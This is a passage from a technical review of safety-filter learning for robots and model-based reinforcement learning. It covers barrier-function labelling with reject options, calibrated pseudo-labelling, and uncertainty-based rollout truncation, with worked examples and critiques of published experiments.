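A model-assigned label lasts for one iteration. When the same state comes up again, the updated networks relabel it, so an early mistake can be corrected. However, step 4 also trains the rejection test on labels that the test helped to assign, so the test is not an independent check on them.

The barrier's training penalises negative values on safe states, positive values on unsafe states, and violations of the barrier inequality on safe states. Earlier methods enforced the inequality for the recorded action, but drivers can act differently in the same state. For the braking car at 12 metres and 10 m/s, the true barrier value is 2, and with κ = 1 the inequality lets it fall by at most 2 per second. A driver who holds a steady speed makes it fall by 10 per second, so enforcing the inequality for that driver's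 action would distort a correct barrier. A valid barrier needs only one action that satisfies the inequality, so Yu and colleagues enforce it for the actor's action.

A barrier that equals zero everywhere incurs none of these penalties, so the barrier can shrink towards that useless solution during training. Yu and colleagues prevent this by dividing the barrier's values by their average over a sample of safe states. Shrinking the whole function then no longer reduces the penalties.

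### One approach to a wall

The earlier driver crashes at a steady 10 m/s. With the simulations' time step of 0.2 seconds, the nine unlabelled states are 2 metres apart, starting 18 metres from the wall and ending 2 metres from it. To show what the rule does under good conditions, this example assumes that the learned barrier already equals the true one and that the actor always proposes full braking. It also assumes that both rejection scores equal the probability of safety from the earlier logistic function. With c = 0.1, a next state passes if this probability is above 90%.

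From the state at 14 metres, braking at 5 m/s² for 0.2 seconds slows the car to 9 m/s and brings it 1.9 metres closer, to 12.1 metres. Stopping from 9 m/s takes 8.1 metres, so the next state has a barrier value of 4. Its score is 0.98. The next state meets both conditions, so the state at 14 metres joins the safe batch.

| Distance from wall (m) | Barrier value after braking | Score | Label assigned | Could the car still stop? |
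|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | Above 0.99 | Safe | Yes |
| 16 | 6 | Above 0.99 | Safe | Yes |
| 14 | 4 | 0.98 | Safe | Yes |
| 12 | 2 | 0.88 | Unsafe | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | Unsafe | Only just |
| 8 | −2 | 0.12 | Unsafe | No |
| 6, 4 and 2 | −4 and below | Below 0.02 | Unsafe | No |

The label at 12 metres is wrong. The car can stop with 2 metres to spare, but the score of 0.88 is below the 0.9 threshold. The rule has no third category for doubtful states, so it labels this one unsafe. The logistic score reaches 0.9 at a margin of 2.2 metres, so these labels put the boundary at 12.2 metres instead of 10. With a filter trained on them, the car would brake early but would not crash.

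Engineers could check the state at 12 metres directly with a simulator. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) starts a simulated robot in a given state, runs a fixed stopping controller, and labels the state by whether the robot comes to rest safely within a time limit. Each run gives a yes or a no, but a network trained on many runs learns the probability of success. If the controller succeeds in seven of ten runs from similar states, the network's best prediction is 70%.

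These labels do not depend on what a network has already learned, but they require a simulator that is accurate in dangerous states. They describe one stopping controller rather than the best possible action.

### Chow's rule and the two classifiers

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method behind the rejection test. The method starts from Chow's rule (1970), which gives the best decisions for a classifier that may refuse to answer, when each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each refusal has a loss of c, where c is less than 0.5.

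Let p be the probability that a state is safe. The answer "safe" has an expected cost of 1 − p, "unsafe" has an expected cost of p, and a refusal costs c. Choosing the cheapest option gives Chow's rule:

- answer "safe" if p > 1 − c;
- answer "unsafe" if p < c;
- refuse otherwise.

With c = 0.1, the classifier refuses whenever p is between 10% and 90%.

The rule depends only on whether p is above c and whether it is above 1 − c. This is useful because neural networks often estimate probabilities badly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train classifiers to make these two comparisons directly. Suppose a wrong "safe" has penalty α and a wrong "unsafe" has penalty 1 − α. Then "safe" has the lower expected penalty when α(1 − p) < (1 − α)p, that is, when p > α. Setting α to c produces a lenient classifier, and setting it to 1 − c produces a strict one.

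If the strict classifier answers "safe", p must be above 1 − c, and Chow's rule also answers "safe". If the lenient classifier answers "unsafe", p is at most c, and Chow's rule also answers "unsafe", apart from an exact tie. The method refuses only in the remaining case, when the lenient classifier answers "safe" and the strict one answers "unsafe".

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the method on text, images and sensor data. One version had the lowest penalty in most comparisons when the researchers deliberately changed 25% of the training labels. In tests with more than two classes, an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold performed almost the same at every refusal penalty. The researchers suggest that it was overconfident and failed to refuse ambiguous inputs. Their guarantees apply to the average penalty over the distribution that produced the training data, so they do not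 limit errors on inputs from elsewhere.

### Ambiguous states and unfamiliar ones

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues' survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes two reasons for withholding a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the outcome is uncertain, as on the braking car's safety boundary, or when the model is too simple to classify the input correctly. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too different from the training examples. It typically uses a separate model that compares the input with the training data, without using the classifier's prediction.

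Chow's rule is a form of ambiguity rejection, because it depends only on how close p is to 50%. Yu and colleagues use it to decide whether a state is in-distribution, but a network can be confident and wrong about states outside its training data. The network trained on speeds below 5 m/s gave a car at 15 m/s, 18 metres from the wall, a 99.6% probability of being safe, although the car could not stop in time. Two classifiers that extrapolated in the same way would both label this state safe, so it would pass the test as a next state.

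A test for ambiguity would reject the familiar car at 5 m/s and 3 metres, which can stop, because its probability of safety was only 62%. Such a test can therefore reject a familiar state near the boundary and accept an unfamiliar one if the model is confident about it.

In the version for several classes, one kind of refusal occurs when no class receives a positive score. Charoenphakdee and colleagues compare this refusal to a distance test, but they caution that such an input may simply be close to a decision boundary.

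Yu and colleagues also changed the condition for passing. In their formula, a state passes only if R₁ > c and R₂ > 1 − c. They describe this as an absence of disagreement, but a state with two low scores fails even though the scores agree. The table compares this condition with Chow's rule for c = 0.1, assuming that each classifier works as intended.

| Next state | Probability of safety | Chow's rule | Test used by Yu and colleagues |
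|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, far from the wall | 98% | Answers "safe" | Passes |
| Familiar, near the boundary | 62% | Refuses | Fails |
| Familiar, about to crash | 2% | Answers "unsafe" | Fails |
| Unfamiliar, network confident | 99.6% | Answers "safe" | Passes |

The change rarely affects the assigned label, because a good barrier is already negative for a familiar state just before a crash, but it does change what the test measures. If the strict classifier labels a state "safe", the lenient one should too, so the pair amounts to a single strict safety classifier. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) similarly describe the method as using cost-sensitive classification to assign safety labels.

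Yu and colleagues' training formula may also fail to make one classifier stricter than the other. Charoenphakdee and colleagues make one classifier stricter by weighting its two kinds of error differently. Yu and colleagues weight both errors equally and instead use a different threshold for each classifier. Their formula penalizes a safe state by the amount its score falls below the threshold, and an unsafe state by the amount its score exceeds it. If the scores can take any value, subtracting each classifier's threshold from its score makes the two training problems identical.

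The two classifiers can still differ because their final layers start from different random weights. But they share every earlier layer, so they can differ less than the separate networks of an ensemble. They are most likely to disagree near the boundary they have both learned, where a small difference can put the two scores on opposite sides of their thresholds, so the test would still mainly detect ambiguity.

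Yu and colleagues set c to 0.1 by hand and do not calibrate it on held-out states, so it does not guarantee that at most 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. Increasing c would make their test accept more states. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the trade-off between refusals and errors and uses conformal prediction to provide error guarantees.

Even if the test worked as intended, the method would have only two outcomes, because it puts refused states in the unsafe batch. With a correct barrier, the rule would in effect label a state safe when its next state has less than a 10% probability of being unsafe. By the formula from the braking example, that threshold is right if a wrong "safe" is nine times as bad as a wrong "unsafe". A designer who considers a wrong "safe" a hundred times as bad would need c to be about 0.01.

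A false rejection also does more damage here than in a system that discards rejected samples, because it adds a wrong label instead of just removing a training example. For example, if the test rejects the next states of 100 out of 500 safe states, the learner trains on those 100 with the label "unsafe".

### Simulations with and without the test

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated robots avoiding fixed obstacles. The robots were a point mass that controlled its own acceleration and two simplified vehicles, the Dubins and bicycle models. The recordings came from controllers that steer away from obstacles, with either fixed or randomised settings. The baseline was a standard learned barrier, which treated a chosen number of states before each collision as unsafe and enforced the barrier inequality for recorded actions. The researchers measured the average success rate over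 100 random layouts.

The baseline did worse when the recordings came from controllers with varied settings. Across all the simulations, the full method learned fastest and was the most stable. Removing the rejection test, so that a positive barrier value was enough for a safe label, noticeably slowed learning. The slowdown was clearest for the point mass, where the barrier quickly overfitted the labelled states and then assigned less useful labels to the others.

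This result supports requiring more than a positive barrier value, but it does not show that detecting unfamiliar states helped, because any second, stricter safety classifier might have had the same effect. Yu and colleagues measured the finished controller's success, not how many assigned labels were correct. They also did not compare labelling refused states unsafe with leaving them out.

The researchers also varied the amount of data for the bicycle model. Even a small number of unlabelled states sped up learning. When there were many unlabelled states, adding labelled ones beyond a certain number made little difference.

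### Thirty runs among pedestrians

For the hardware trial, Yu and colleagues used a wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s. They drove it by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, deliberately including about 25 minutes of failed runs. The nine unlabelled steps before each collision together lasted 1.35 seconds, in which the robot could travel at most 30 centimetres. The state included the robot's position and motion and the recent positions of individual pedestrians.

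The table shows results from 30 runs per method. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, and assume independent runs. Times and closest distances are averages over successful runs only. ROS 1 and ROS 2 are versions of a widely used collection of robot software.

| Method | Successful runs | 95% interval | Time (s) | Closest distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
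| Yu and colleagues | 28 (93.3%) | 79–98% | 36.5 | 0.58 |
| ROS 2 navigation | 26 (86.7%) | 70–95% | 40.3 | 0.68 |
| ROS 1 navigation | 24 (80.0%) | 63–90% | 44.7 | 0.70 |
| Steering away from obstacles | 24 (80.0%) | 63–90% | 35.1 | 0.67 |
| Standard learned barrier | 14 (46.7%) | 30–64% | 35.5 | 0.61 |

The advantage over the standard barrier is much too large to attribute to chance. The advantage over ROS 2 is only two runs. If the two systems were equally reliable and had six failures between them, a gap of two or more runs would occur about two-thirds of the time.

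With the new method, the robot also passed closer to pedestrians than with any of the others. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundary is accurate, since the robot could manoeuvre tightly and still succeed. Passing closer also leaves less room for error if a pedestrian does something unexpected.

They attribute the method's failures to pedestrian movements that differed from the training data. The controller also applies the rejection test at run time, discarding any action whose predicted next state fails it. A good test for unfamiliar states should help most in these situations. The test may have missed unfamiliar states, although a pedestrian's sudden turn could also cause a failure even if the test had flagged the state as unfamiliar.

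The trial does not isolate the benefit of the model-assigned labels, because the successful system combined them with the actor, the rescaled barrier and the run-time test, and the researchers did not try the robot with just one of the four removed. They attribute much of the standard barrier's poor performance to its training on recorded actions. Because the human drivers varied in caution, the barrier had to accommodate the most conservative action, and the robot drove in loops and took long detours. The standard barrier also made little use of the failed runs, which were more than half of the data.

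Two later papers, *V-OCBF* and one by Tabbara and Sibai, propose other ways to learn barriers from offline data. Each compares its method with several others, but neither includes this one, so their comparisons do not settle the matter.

### Calibrating the model before accepting its labels

Research on images can test model-assigned labels more directly, because the true labels are available. In *CaliMatch*, Bae, Kim and Do (2025) study collections where some unlabelled images belong to classes missing from the labelled images. In one test, the labelled images show six kinds of animal, but the unlabelled ones also include vehicles. A model that confidently labels a truck as a horse would train on that mistake.

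CaliMatch builds on a method called FixMatch. When the model gives a confident answer for a slightly altered image, such as a flipped one, FixMatch trains it to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. CaliMatch adds an out-of-distribution detector, which consists of a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class. If pₖ is the main classifier's probability for class k and qₖ is the detector's, the system accepts an image only when

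Σₖ pₖqₖ > 0.5 and the largest pₖ > 0.95.

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 97% probability of being a dog, but the detector's probability for "dog" is 40%. The sum is at most 0.42, so CaliMatch rejects the image and does not label it in that iteration. It can accept the image later if the probabilities change.

Overconfidence would undermine both conditions, so Bae and colleagues correct the probabilities during training. After each pass through the data, they group held-out images by the classifier's confidence and measure its accuracy in each group. For example, if the classifier is right about only 85% of the images in its most confident group, the target for a labelled training image in that group becomes 85% for the correct class and 3% for each of the other five, instead of 100% and 0%.

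The detector is corrected in a similar way. The system also learns two scaling factors that make the probabilities less extreme where necessary. A correction after training would be too late because the model would already have learned from its confident mistakes.

The table shows classification accuracy when 60% of the unlabelled images belonged to unknown classes. OpenMatch is an earlier method that is almost the same as CaliMatch without calibration. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, while CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet cover many more categories than CIFAR-10.

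| Training method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 85.8% | 77.0% | 60.2% | 39.7% |
| OpenMatch, no calibration | 95.7% | 86.2% | 65.7% | 44.0% |
| Detector calibrated | 96.1% | 86.5% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| Classifier calibrated | 96.2% | 87.6% | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| Both calibrated (CaliMatch) | 96.6% | 87.6% | 68.6% | 44.7% |

On these four collections, each tested at two proportions of unknown classes, CaliMatch had the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons with other methods and was almost level with the best in the eighth. On ImageNet, it reached 63.0%, compared with 61.8% for OpenMatch and 56.7% for training on labelled images alone.

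Most of the improvement over OpenMatch came from calibrating the classifier. Calibrating the detector made its probabilities more accurate but did not consistently improve its detection of unknown classes. On CIFAR-100, calibrating the detector as well as the classifier cut the detector's calibration error from 0.32 to 0.11, but its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Classification accuracy still rose by 1.6 percentage points. Bae and colleagues suggest that the encoder shared by the classifier and the detector benefits from training on the corrected targets.

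An acceptance rule based on poor probabilities can give worse results than training without unlabelled data. With a DenseNet-121 network, OpenMatch reached 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.2% for the same network trained only on labelled images. CaliMatch reached 80.8%.

Bae and colleagues calibrated the probabilities but took the thresholds, 0.5 and 0.95, from earlier studies. On ImageNet, they lowered the confidence threshold to 0.7. The exact values mattered little on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed between 87.2% and 88.2% across 12 combinations of thresholds.

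Their theory gives only a weak guarantee at these settings. It bounds the probability of accepting a wrong label or an unknown class by 1 minus the lower threshold, plus the calibration error. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound is at least 50%. It also assumes that the probabilities are accurate for unlabelled images, including those from unknown classes. The labelled data contain no examples of those classes, so they can't be used to check this assumption.

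### What carries over to control

A robotics engineer could use CaliMatch's two separate conditions, one on the model's answer and one on whether the input is familiar. For a barrier, the engineer would still require B(x′) to be positive but would replace the paired classifiers with a novelty score. The car at 15 m/s would then have to pass a test comparing its speed with the recorded speeds, however large B(x′) was.

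CaliMatch's calibration step is harder to transfer because it needs correct labels for examples like those the model will label. In the image data, labelled and unlabelled dogs come from the same collection, but in the driving data only safe drives and collisions are labelled, not the states in between. Suppose that, at 10 m/s, every labelled safe state is at least 20 metres from the wall and every labelled unsafe state is at the wall. Boundaries at 5 metres and 15 metres would both classify all of these states correctly. Both would also be perfectly accurate on held-out states of the same kind, so the calibration step would have nothing to correct.

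The barrier inequality supplies some of the missing information because it uses the robot's dynamics. For example, a boundary at 5 metres is inconsistent with a braking distance of 10 metres. But to check the assigned labels, engineers would need true labels for a sample of states near the boundary. They could get these from simulated stops or from braking tests towards a soft target. They could also use this sample to measure wrong "safe" labels separately from wrong "unsafe" ones, which an overall accuracy figure combines.

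Engineers can also train on refused samples without assigning them a class. *Let the Void Be Void*, by Choi, Park and colleagues, describes SkipAlign, a system that pulls an image's features towards those of a known class only if both the classifier and an out-of-distribution detector are confident. It gently pushes the features of other images away from all known classes. The paper compares SkipAlign with SCOMatch, which puts every unfamiliar image into a single extra class.

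With 50 labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, SkipAlign and SCOMatch classified familiar images about equally well, at 93.1% and 92.4%. But SkipAlign's average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, including kinds absent from the unlabelled training data, was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for SCOMatch. Choi and colleagues argue that using a single class for everything unfamiliar makes a model overfit the examples it has seen. Yu and colleagues' method similarly mixes collisions with refused states in its unsafe set, although results on images cannot establish that a barrier would overfit in the same way.

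*Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) applies model-assigned labels to robot control, where each label is an action for the robot to imitate. The method relabels a robot's past attempts using its latest policy, then keeps only the new labels that later saved versions of the policy agree with. Agreement does not guarantee that a label is correct, so the method uses a set of acceptable actions instead of requiring an exact match. Steps with neither an accepted label nor human guidance do not contribute to the training loss.

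## Leaving unreliable samples out of training

The labelling method of Yu, Farrell and colleagues trains on refused states as if they were unsafe. A learner can instead leave them out of training. Researchers have studied this option mostly in model-based reinforcement learning, where a controller, called a policy, learns partly from experience that another network generates. Most of their experiments reward simulated robots for running or completing a task, so they measure reward rather than collisions.

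### Generated experience and compounding errors

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers usually train an ensemble of such models on recorded data and then generate new experience in a loop:

1. Pick a recorded state.
2. Let the policy choose an action.
3. Let one network from the ensemble, chosen at random, predict the next state.
4. Store the transition, which consists of the state, action, reward and next state.
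5. Use the predicted state as the next input and repeat, up to a maximum number of steps.

The resulting trajectory is called a rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for training on rollouts. Rollouts supply far more transitions than the robot has recorded, and they contain the current policy's actions instead of those of older policies.

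Each prediction starts from the one before, so errors build up. Suppose the model has learned that the car brakes at 5.5 m/s² when the true figure is 5 m/s². After one step of 0.2 seconds, the predicted speed is wrong by 0.1 m/s and the position by 1 centimetre. After ten steps, the speed is wrong by 1 m/s and the position by 1 metre. In a rollout that starts at 15 m/s and 21 metres from the wall, the model predicts that the car will stop about half a metre short, but the real car would hit the wall at 3.9 m/s.

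The braking error in this example is the same at every step. A network's error can also grow from step to step, because its wrong predictions can lead to states unlike its training data.

Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, prove a bound on the damage:

true return ≥ return in the model − (2r_max/(1 − γ)) Σₜ γᵗδₜ.

The return is the total discounted reward, r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. The model error δₜ is the average total variation distance between the model and reality at step t. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its real probability.

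With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 at every step, the bound subtracts 198, although no policy can have a return above 100. A related bound covers trajectories that use the model for at most five steps and then follow the real dynamics. If the error never exceeds 0.01 in those five steps, the gap is at most 9.8. Using the model less often, or only where it is accurate, therefore tightens the bound.

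### Dropping single transitions

Masked model-based actor-critic (M2AC), the method that Pan and colleagues built on this result, discards the least certain transitions. Its score compares the prediction pₖ of the network that generated the transition with the combined prediction p₋ₖ of all the others:

score(x, u) = D_KL(pₖ ‖ p₋ₖ),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

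At each step, M2AC generates a batch of transitions, ranks them by score and keeps a set share of the most certain, rather than applying a fixed threshold. For one-step rollouts, it keeps half. For rollouts of up to four steps, it keeps 40% of the first steps, then 30%, 20% and 10% of the later ones. This rule requires only that the score rank transitions well, but it keeps the same share however unfamiliar the batch is. If all 1,000 first steps in a batch came from an icy road absent from the model's training data, M2AC would still keep 400 of them.

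The standard form of the method continues a rollout after discarding a transition, so it may keep later steps that follow from a discarded prediction. Pan and colleagues also tried stopping the rollout at that point. This was faster but gave worse results, which they attribute to a less varied set of transitions.

The clearest test of withholding used a simulated two-legged runner with noise added to its actions, and varied only the share of generated transitions kept for training. Performance changed little across most settings but fell when M2AC kept 90% of the transitions in long rollouts. Pan and colleagues also compared M2AC with model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an earlier method that keeps every generated transition. MBPO's performance dropped rapidly when rollouts were longer than one step, while M2AC could benefit from the extra steps. This comparison does not isolate the effect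 of withholding, because M2AC also subtracts a small uncertainty penalty from the reward.

### Ending the rollout

MACURA, the method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, ends a rollout at the first uncertain transition. Its score averages a divergence over every pair of networks. For two normal predictions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence is

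Δ²/(8σ²).

The two networks that predicted stopping distances of 9.2 and 10.8 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, score 0.89. Like the Jensen-Rényi divergence, this score exaggerates tiny disagreements between very confident networks, but it has no upper limit. For example, two predictions with means 1 centimetre apart and standard deviations of 1 millimetre score 12.5.

MACURA updates its threshold in each round of training. It starts many rollouts from recorded states, takes the 95th percentile of their first-step scores, and averages the percentiles from all rounds so far. The threshold is this average multiplied by a factor ξ, which engineers tune for each task. If three rounds give percentiles of 2, 1.5 and 1, and ξ is 2, the threshold is 3. MACURA stores each transition that scores below the threshold and stops the rollout when a transition fails this test, or after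 ten steps. It also trains the policy less when the rollouts produce less data.

Frauenknecht and colleagues varied ξ on a simulated humanoid. A high value made learning unstable because the policy exploited the model's errors. A low value also made it unstable, and they suspect this was because strict rejection left too narrow a range of data, so the network that estimates future reward overfitted. Replacing the threshold with M2AC's ranking rule substantially reduced performance, and fixing the threshold at either of two values destabilised training. These tests are better evidence for the stopping rule than the main comparison with MBPO and M2AC, because MACURA also explored the environment differently in that comparison.

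MACURA tests each step separately, so many small errors can still add up. *Infoprop*, a method that Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, keeps a running total. It treats the model's prediction as a noisy measurement of the true next state. If the outcome has natural variance a and the networks' disagreement adds variance e, the uncertainty that remains about the true state has variance

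ae/(a + e).

Infoprop's score is the entropy of this remaining uncertainty, measured in bits at a chosen resolution. With a = 0.36 m² and e = 0.64 m², the values for the disagreeing networks, the remaining standard deviation is 0.48 metres, which gives a score of 4.3 bits at a resolution of 10 centimetres. If e falls to 0.01 m², the score falls to 2.0 bits. Besides rejecting some samples, Infoprop uses this calculation to remove the extra spread that disagreement adds to the generated states.

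After each round of model training, Infoprop computes the score for every recorded transition, separately for each state variable, and uses these scores to set two limits per variable. The score of a single step may not exceed the 99th percentile of the recorded scores, and the running total over a rollout may not exceed 100 times the 1st percentile. The rollout ends when any variable exceeds either limit. For example, if the 1st percentile is 1 bit, a rollout can last 50 steps at 2 bits each or 25 steps at 4 bits each.

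On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed closer to the real distribution than MACURA's ten-step rollouts. Infoprop's overall performance on the main tasks matched or exceeded MACURA's, but training became unstable on the humanoid.

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested different single-step limits on the hopper. The strictest, the 97th percentile, gave the most accurate data but unstable learning, while the 99.99th percentile gave more stable learning than the standard setting. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the policy and value networks, made learning stable even at the strictest limit. The instability therefore came from the policy's training procedure, which could not handle a large supply of very similar, accurate samples, rather than from poor data.

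### Longer rollouts and other current approaches

Work from late 2025 and 2026 supports ending rollouts based on uncertainty but casts doubt on the older preference for short ones. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train policies from a fixed set of recorded data and stop a rollout only when ensemble disagreement exceeds a high percentile of its values on that data. Their system, NEUBAY, routinely generates rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

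Cutting a rollout does not remove the need to estimate what happens next. The training target for a rollout of H steps is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(x_H, u_H),

where Q estimates all the reward after the cut. As Fujimoto and colleagues showed, Q can be far too high for unfamiliar actions. With γ = 0.99, the weight on Q is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Longer rollouts therefore rely less on Q and more on the dynamics model, which helps only while the model remains accurate.

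Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was competitive with leading methods that penalise uncertainty or use short rollouts, and it achieved the best published results on seven. Versions limited to short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated future reward.

A similar stopping rule can reduce the computation needed to train the dynamics model. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) trains a model to predict long sequences from its own earlier predictions, and stops each sequence when disagreement between five output heads passes a threshold, but never before the fourth step. The threshold is the median disagreement for predictions two steps ahead, measured at the end of a warm-up period.

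The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot. Errors are root-mean-square errors on normalised states, averaged over three training runs. RWM-U is an earlier training method.

| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
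| Stop when uncertain | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive stopping rule used 72% fewer steps than always predicting 32 steps. Most of that saving comes from shorter sequences, since always predicting eight steps saved 66%. The adaptive rule's main advantage over the eight-step rule was its lower error over 160 steps. The adaptive rule avoids training on predictions whose starting points are already badly wrong. It does not remove wrong labels in this setting, because the recordings contain the correct next states.

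Other recent systems use a variety of rules. *WOMBET* (2026) discards a whole generated trajectory unless its uncertainty and return both meet user-set limits. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), which trains several agents together, keeps uncertain transitions but samples them less often. *WorldSample* (2026) selects generated transitions by their estimated values and reduces their influence while the policy is still uncertain on real states. *WIMLE* (2026) sets the rollout length by hand for each task, up to eight steps, and leaves uncertainty-based lengths to future work.

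### Penalising uncertain transitions

Another option is to keep every generated transition but lower its reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with

r − λe(x, u),

where e estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if e is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is no higher than its true return. Improving the penalised return then raises a guaranteed minimum.

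In theory, the penalty can cancel almost the entire reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 if e measures total variation distance, so an error of 0.01 produces a penalty of 0.99. In practice, engineers choose λ by hand, and MOPO's estimate of e has no guarantee.

That estimate is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which mostly reflects noise in the outcome. In the earlier stopping-distance example, each network predicted a standard deviation of 1 metre for the well-recorded stops, where the networks agreed, and 0.6 metres for the poorly recorded ones, where they disagreed. MOPO would therefore penalise the well-recorded stops more heavily.

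Penalizing a transition also affects training differently from dropping it. Suppose a policy can brake or swerve. The recordings cover braking well but do not cover swerving, and the current value estimates are 10 for braking and 12 for swerving. The model generates a swerve with a training target of 14 and an error estimate of 3. Each update moves the value estimate for swerving a tenth of the way to the target, which stays fixed for simplicity.

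| Treatment of the generated swerve | Target | Value after one update | Value after many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it unchanged | 14 | 12.2 | 14 |
| Give it a quarter of the weight | 14 | 12.05 | 14 |
| Penalise it with λ = 1 | 11 | 11.9 | 11 |
| Penalise it with λ = 2 | 8 | 11.6 | 8 |
| Drop it | None | 12 | 12, unless other samples change it |

Only the stronger penalty makes the policy prefer braking. Dropping the swerve sample removes a misleading target but does not correct the existing overestimate. Giving the sample less weight slows the change in the estimate but leads to the same final value, because no other sample covers that action. If the data also included a real swerve with a target of 5, reducing the generated sample's weight to a quarter would lower the final value from 9.5 to 6.8.

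Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested MOPO with and without the penalty. The first two tasks in the table use standard recordings. In the other two, the robot must learn to jump while running or to run at an angle, which the recordings were not meant to teach. The figures are average returns, with standard deviations across training runs.

| Task | With penalty | With penalty on disagreement | Without penalty |
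|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,449 ± 115 | 6,409 ± 429 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,924 ± 752 | 1,421 ± 359 |
| Runner, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,577 ± 461 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Four-legged robot, new direction | 2,531 ± 137 | 2,256 ± 288 | 19 ± 49 |

The penalty mattered most where the policy had to act differently from the recorded behaviour. On the first task, the average result was the same with the penalty, but results varied less between runs. Penalising disagreement worked about as well on the standard tasks but somewhat worse on the other two.

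A soft penalty lets a policy pass briefly through uncertain states if the later reward is high enough. MOReL, also from 2020, instead ends the trajectory as a failure when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots.

A penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions that are good. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times as large. With a strong enough penalty, the policy always chooses the first lever, even if the second pays out every time. Without a penalty, their agent briefly tries the second lever after deployment and keeps whichever pays more. Trying an unfamiliar action this way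 could do much more harm in a car.

### Removing samples by their influence

Unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign that a sample will harm training. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) instead estimates each sample's effect on predictions in dangerous situations. It builds on Kim and colleagues' adaptive barrier filter, which uses an ensemble to predict a safety loss for each candidate setting.

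Their method, DA-CBF, trains the ensemble once and saves its weights wₖ at ten points during training. It then uses a technique called TracIn to score each training sample zᵢ:

influence(zᵢ) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; wₖ) · ḡₖ.

Here ηₖ is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the prediction loss and ḡₖ is the average gradient over 68 test examples with high safety losses. DA-CBF combines influence, weighted 0.7, with self-influence, weighted 0.3. Self-influence is Σₖ ηₖ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ; wₖ)‖², which is large for samples that strongly affect the model's weights. DA-CBF then removes the 10% of samples with the highest combined scores and retrains.

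The rule appears to have the wrong sign, because Li, Li and Chen treat a positive influence as harmful. Training on zᵢ moves the weights by −ηₖ∇ℓ(zᵢ; wₖ), which changes the average test loss by about −ηₖ∇ℓ(zᵢ; wₖ) · ḡₖ. A positive influence therefore means that the sample reduces the loss on dangerous examples, as the expansion in their proof also implies. They report that 80.8% of the training samples have positive influence, which would be unsurprising if most samples help.

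Even so, the retrained models had much lower test errors.

| Training data | Samples | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1,050 | 4.39 |
| 5% removed | 698 | 2.94 |
| 10% removed | 661 | 2.83 |
| 15% removed | 625 | 2.82 |
| 20% removed | 588 | 2.93 |

The sample counts make this improvement hard to interpret. Removing 5% of 1,050 samples should leave about 998, not 698. The four smaller sets match 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of 735, so they seem to come from a smaller pool, and the table has no model trained on all 735. Almost all of the improvement appears at the first removal, so a different data split could explain much of it. The experiments also don't test random removal for comparison. Removing samples with high self-influence may still have helped, because wrong labels and outliers often have large gradients.

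In a simulation with 16 obstacles, DA-CBF had no collisions, while the same adaptive filter without data removal had three. The two behaved identically in 20 runs with a single obstacle. This is weak evidence of a general safety benefit because the difference appeared in only one difficult layout.

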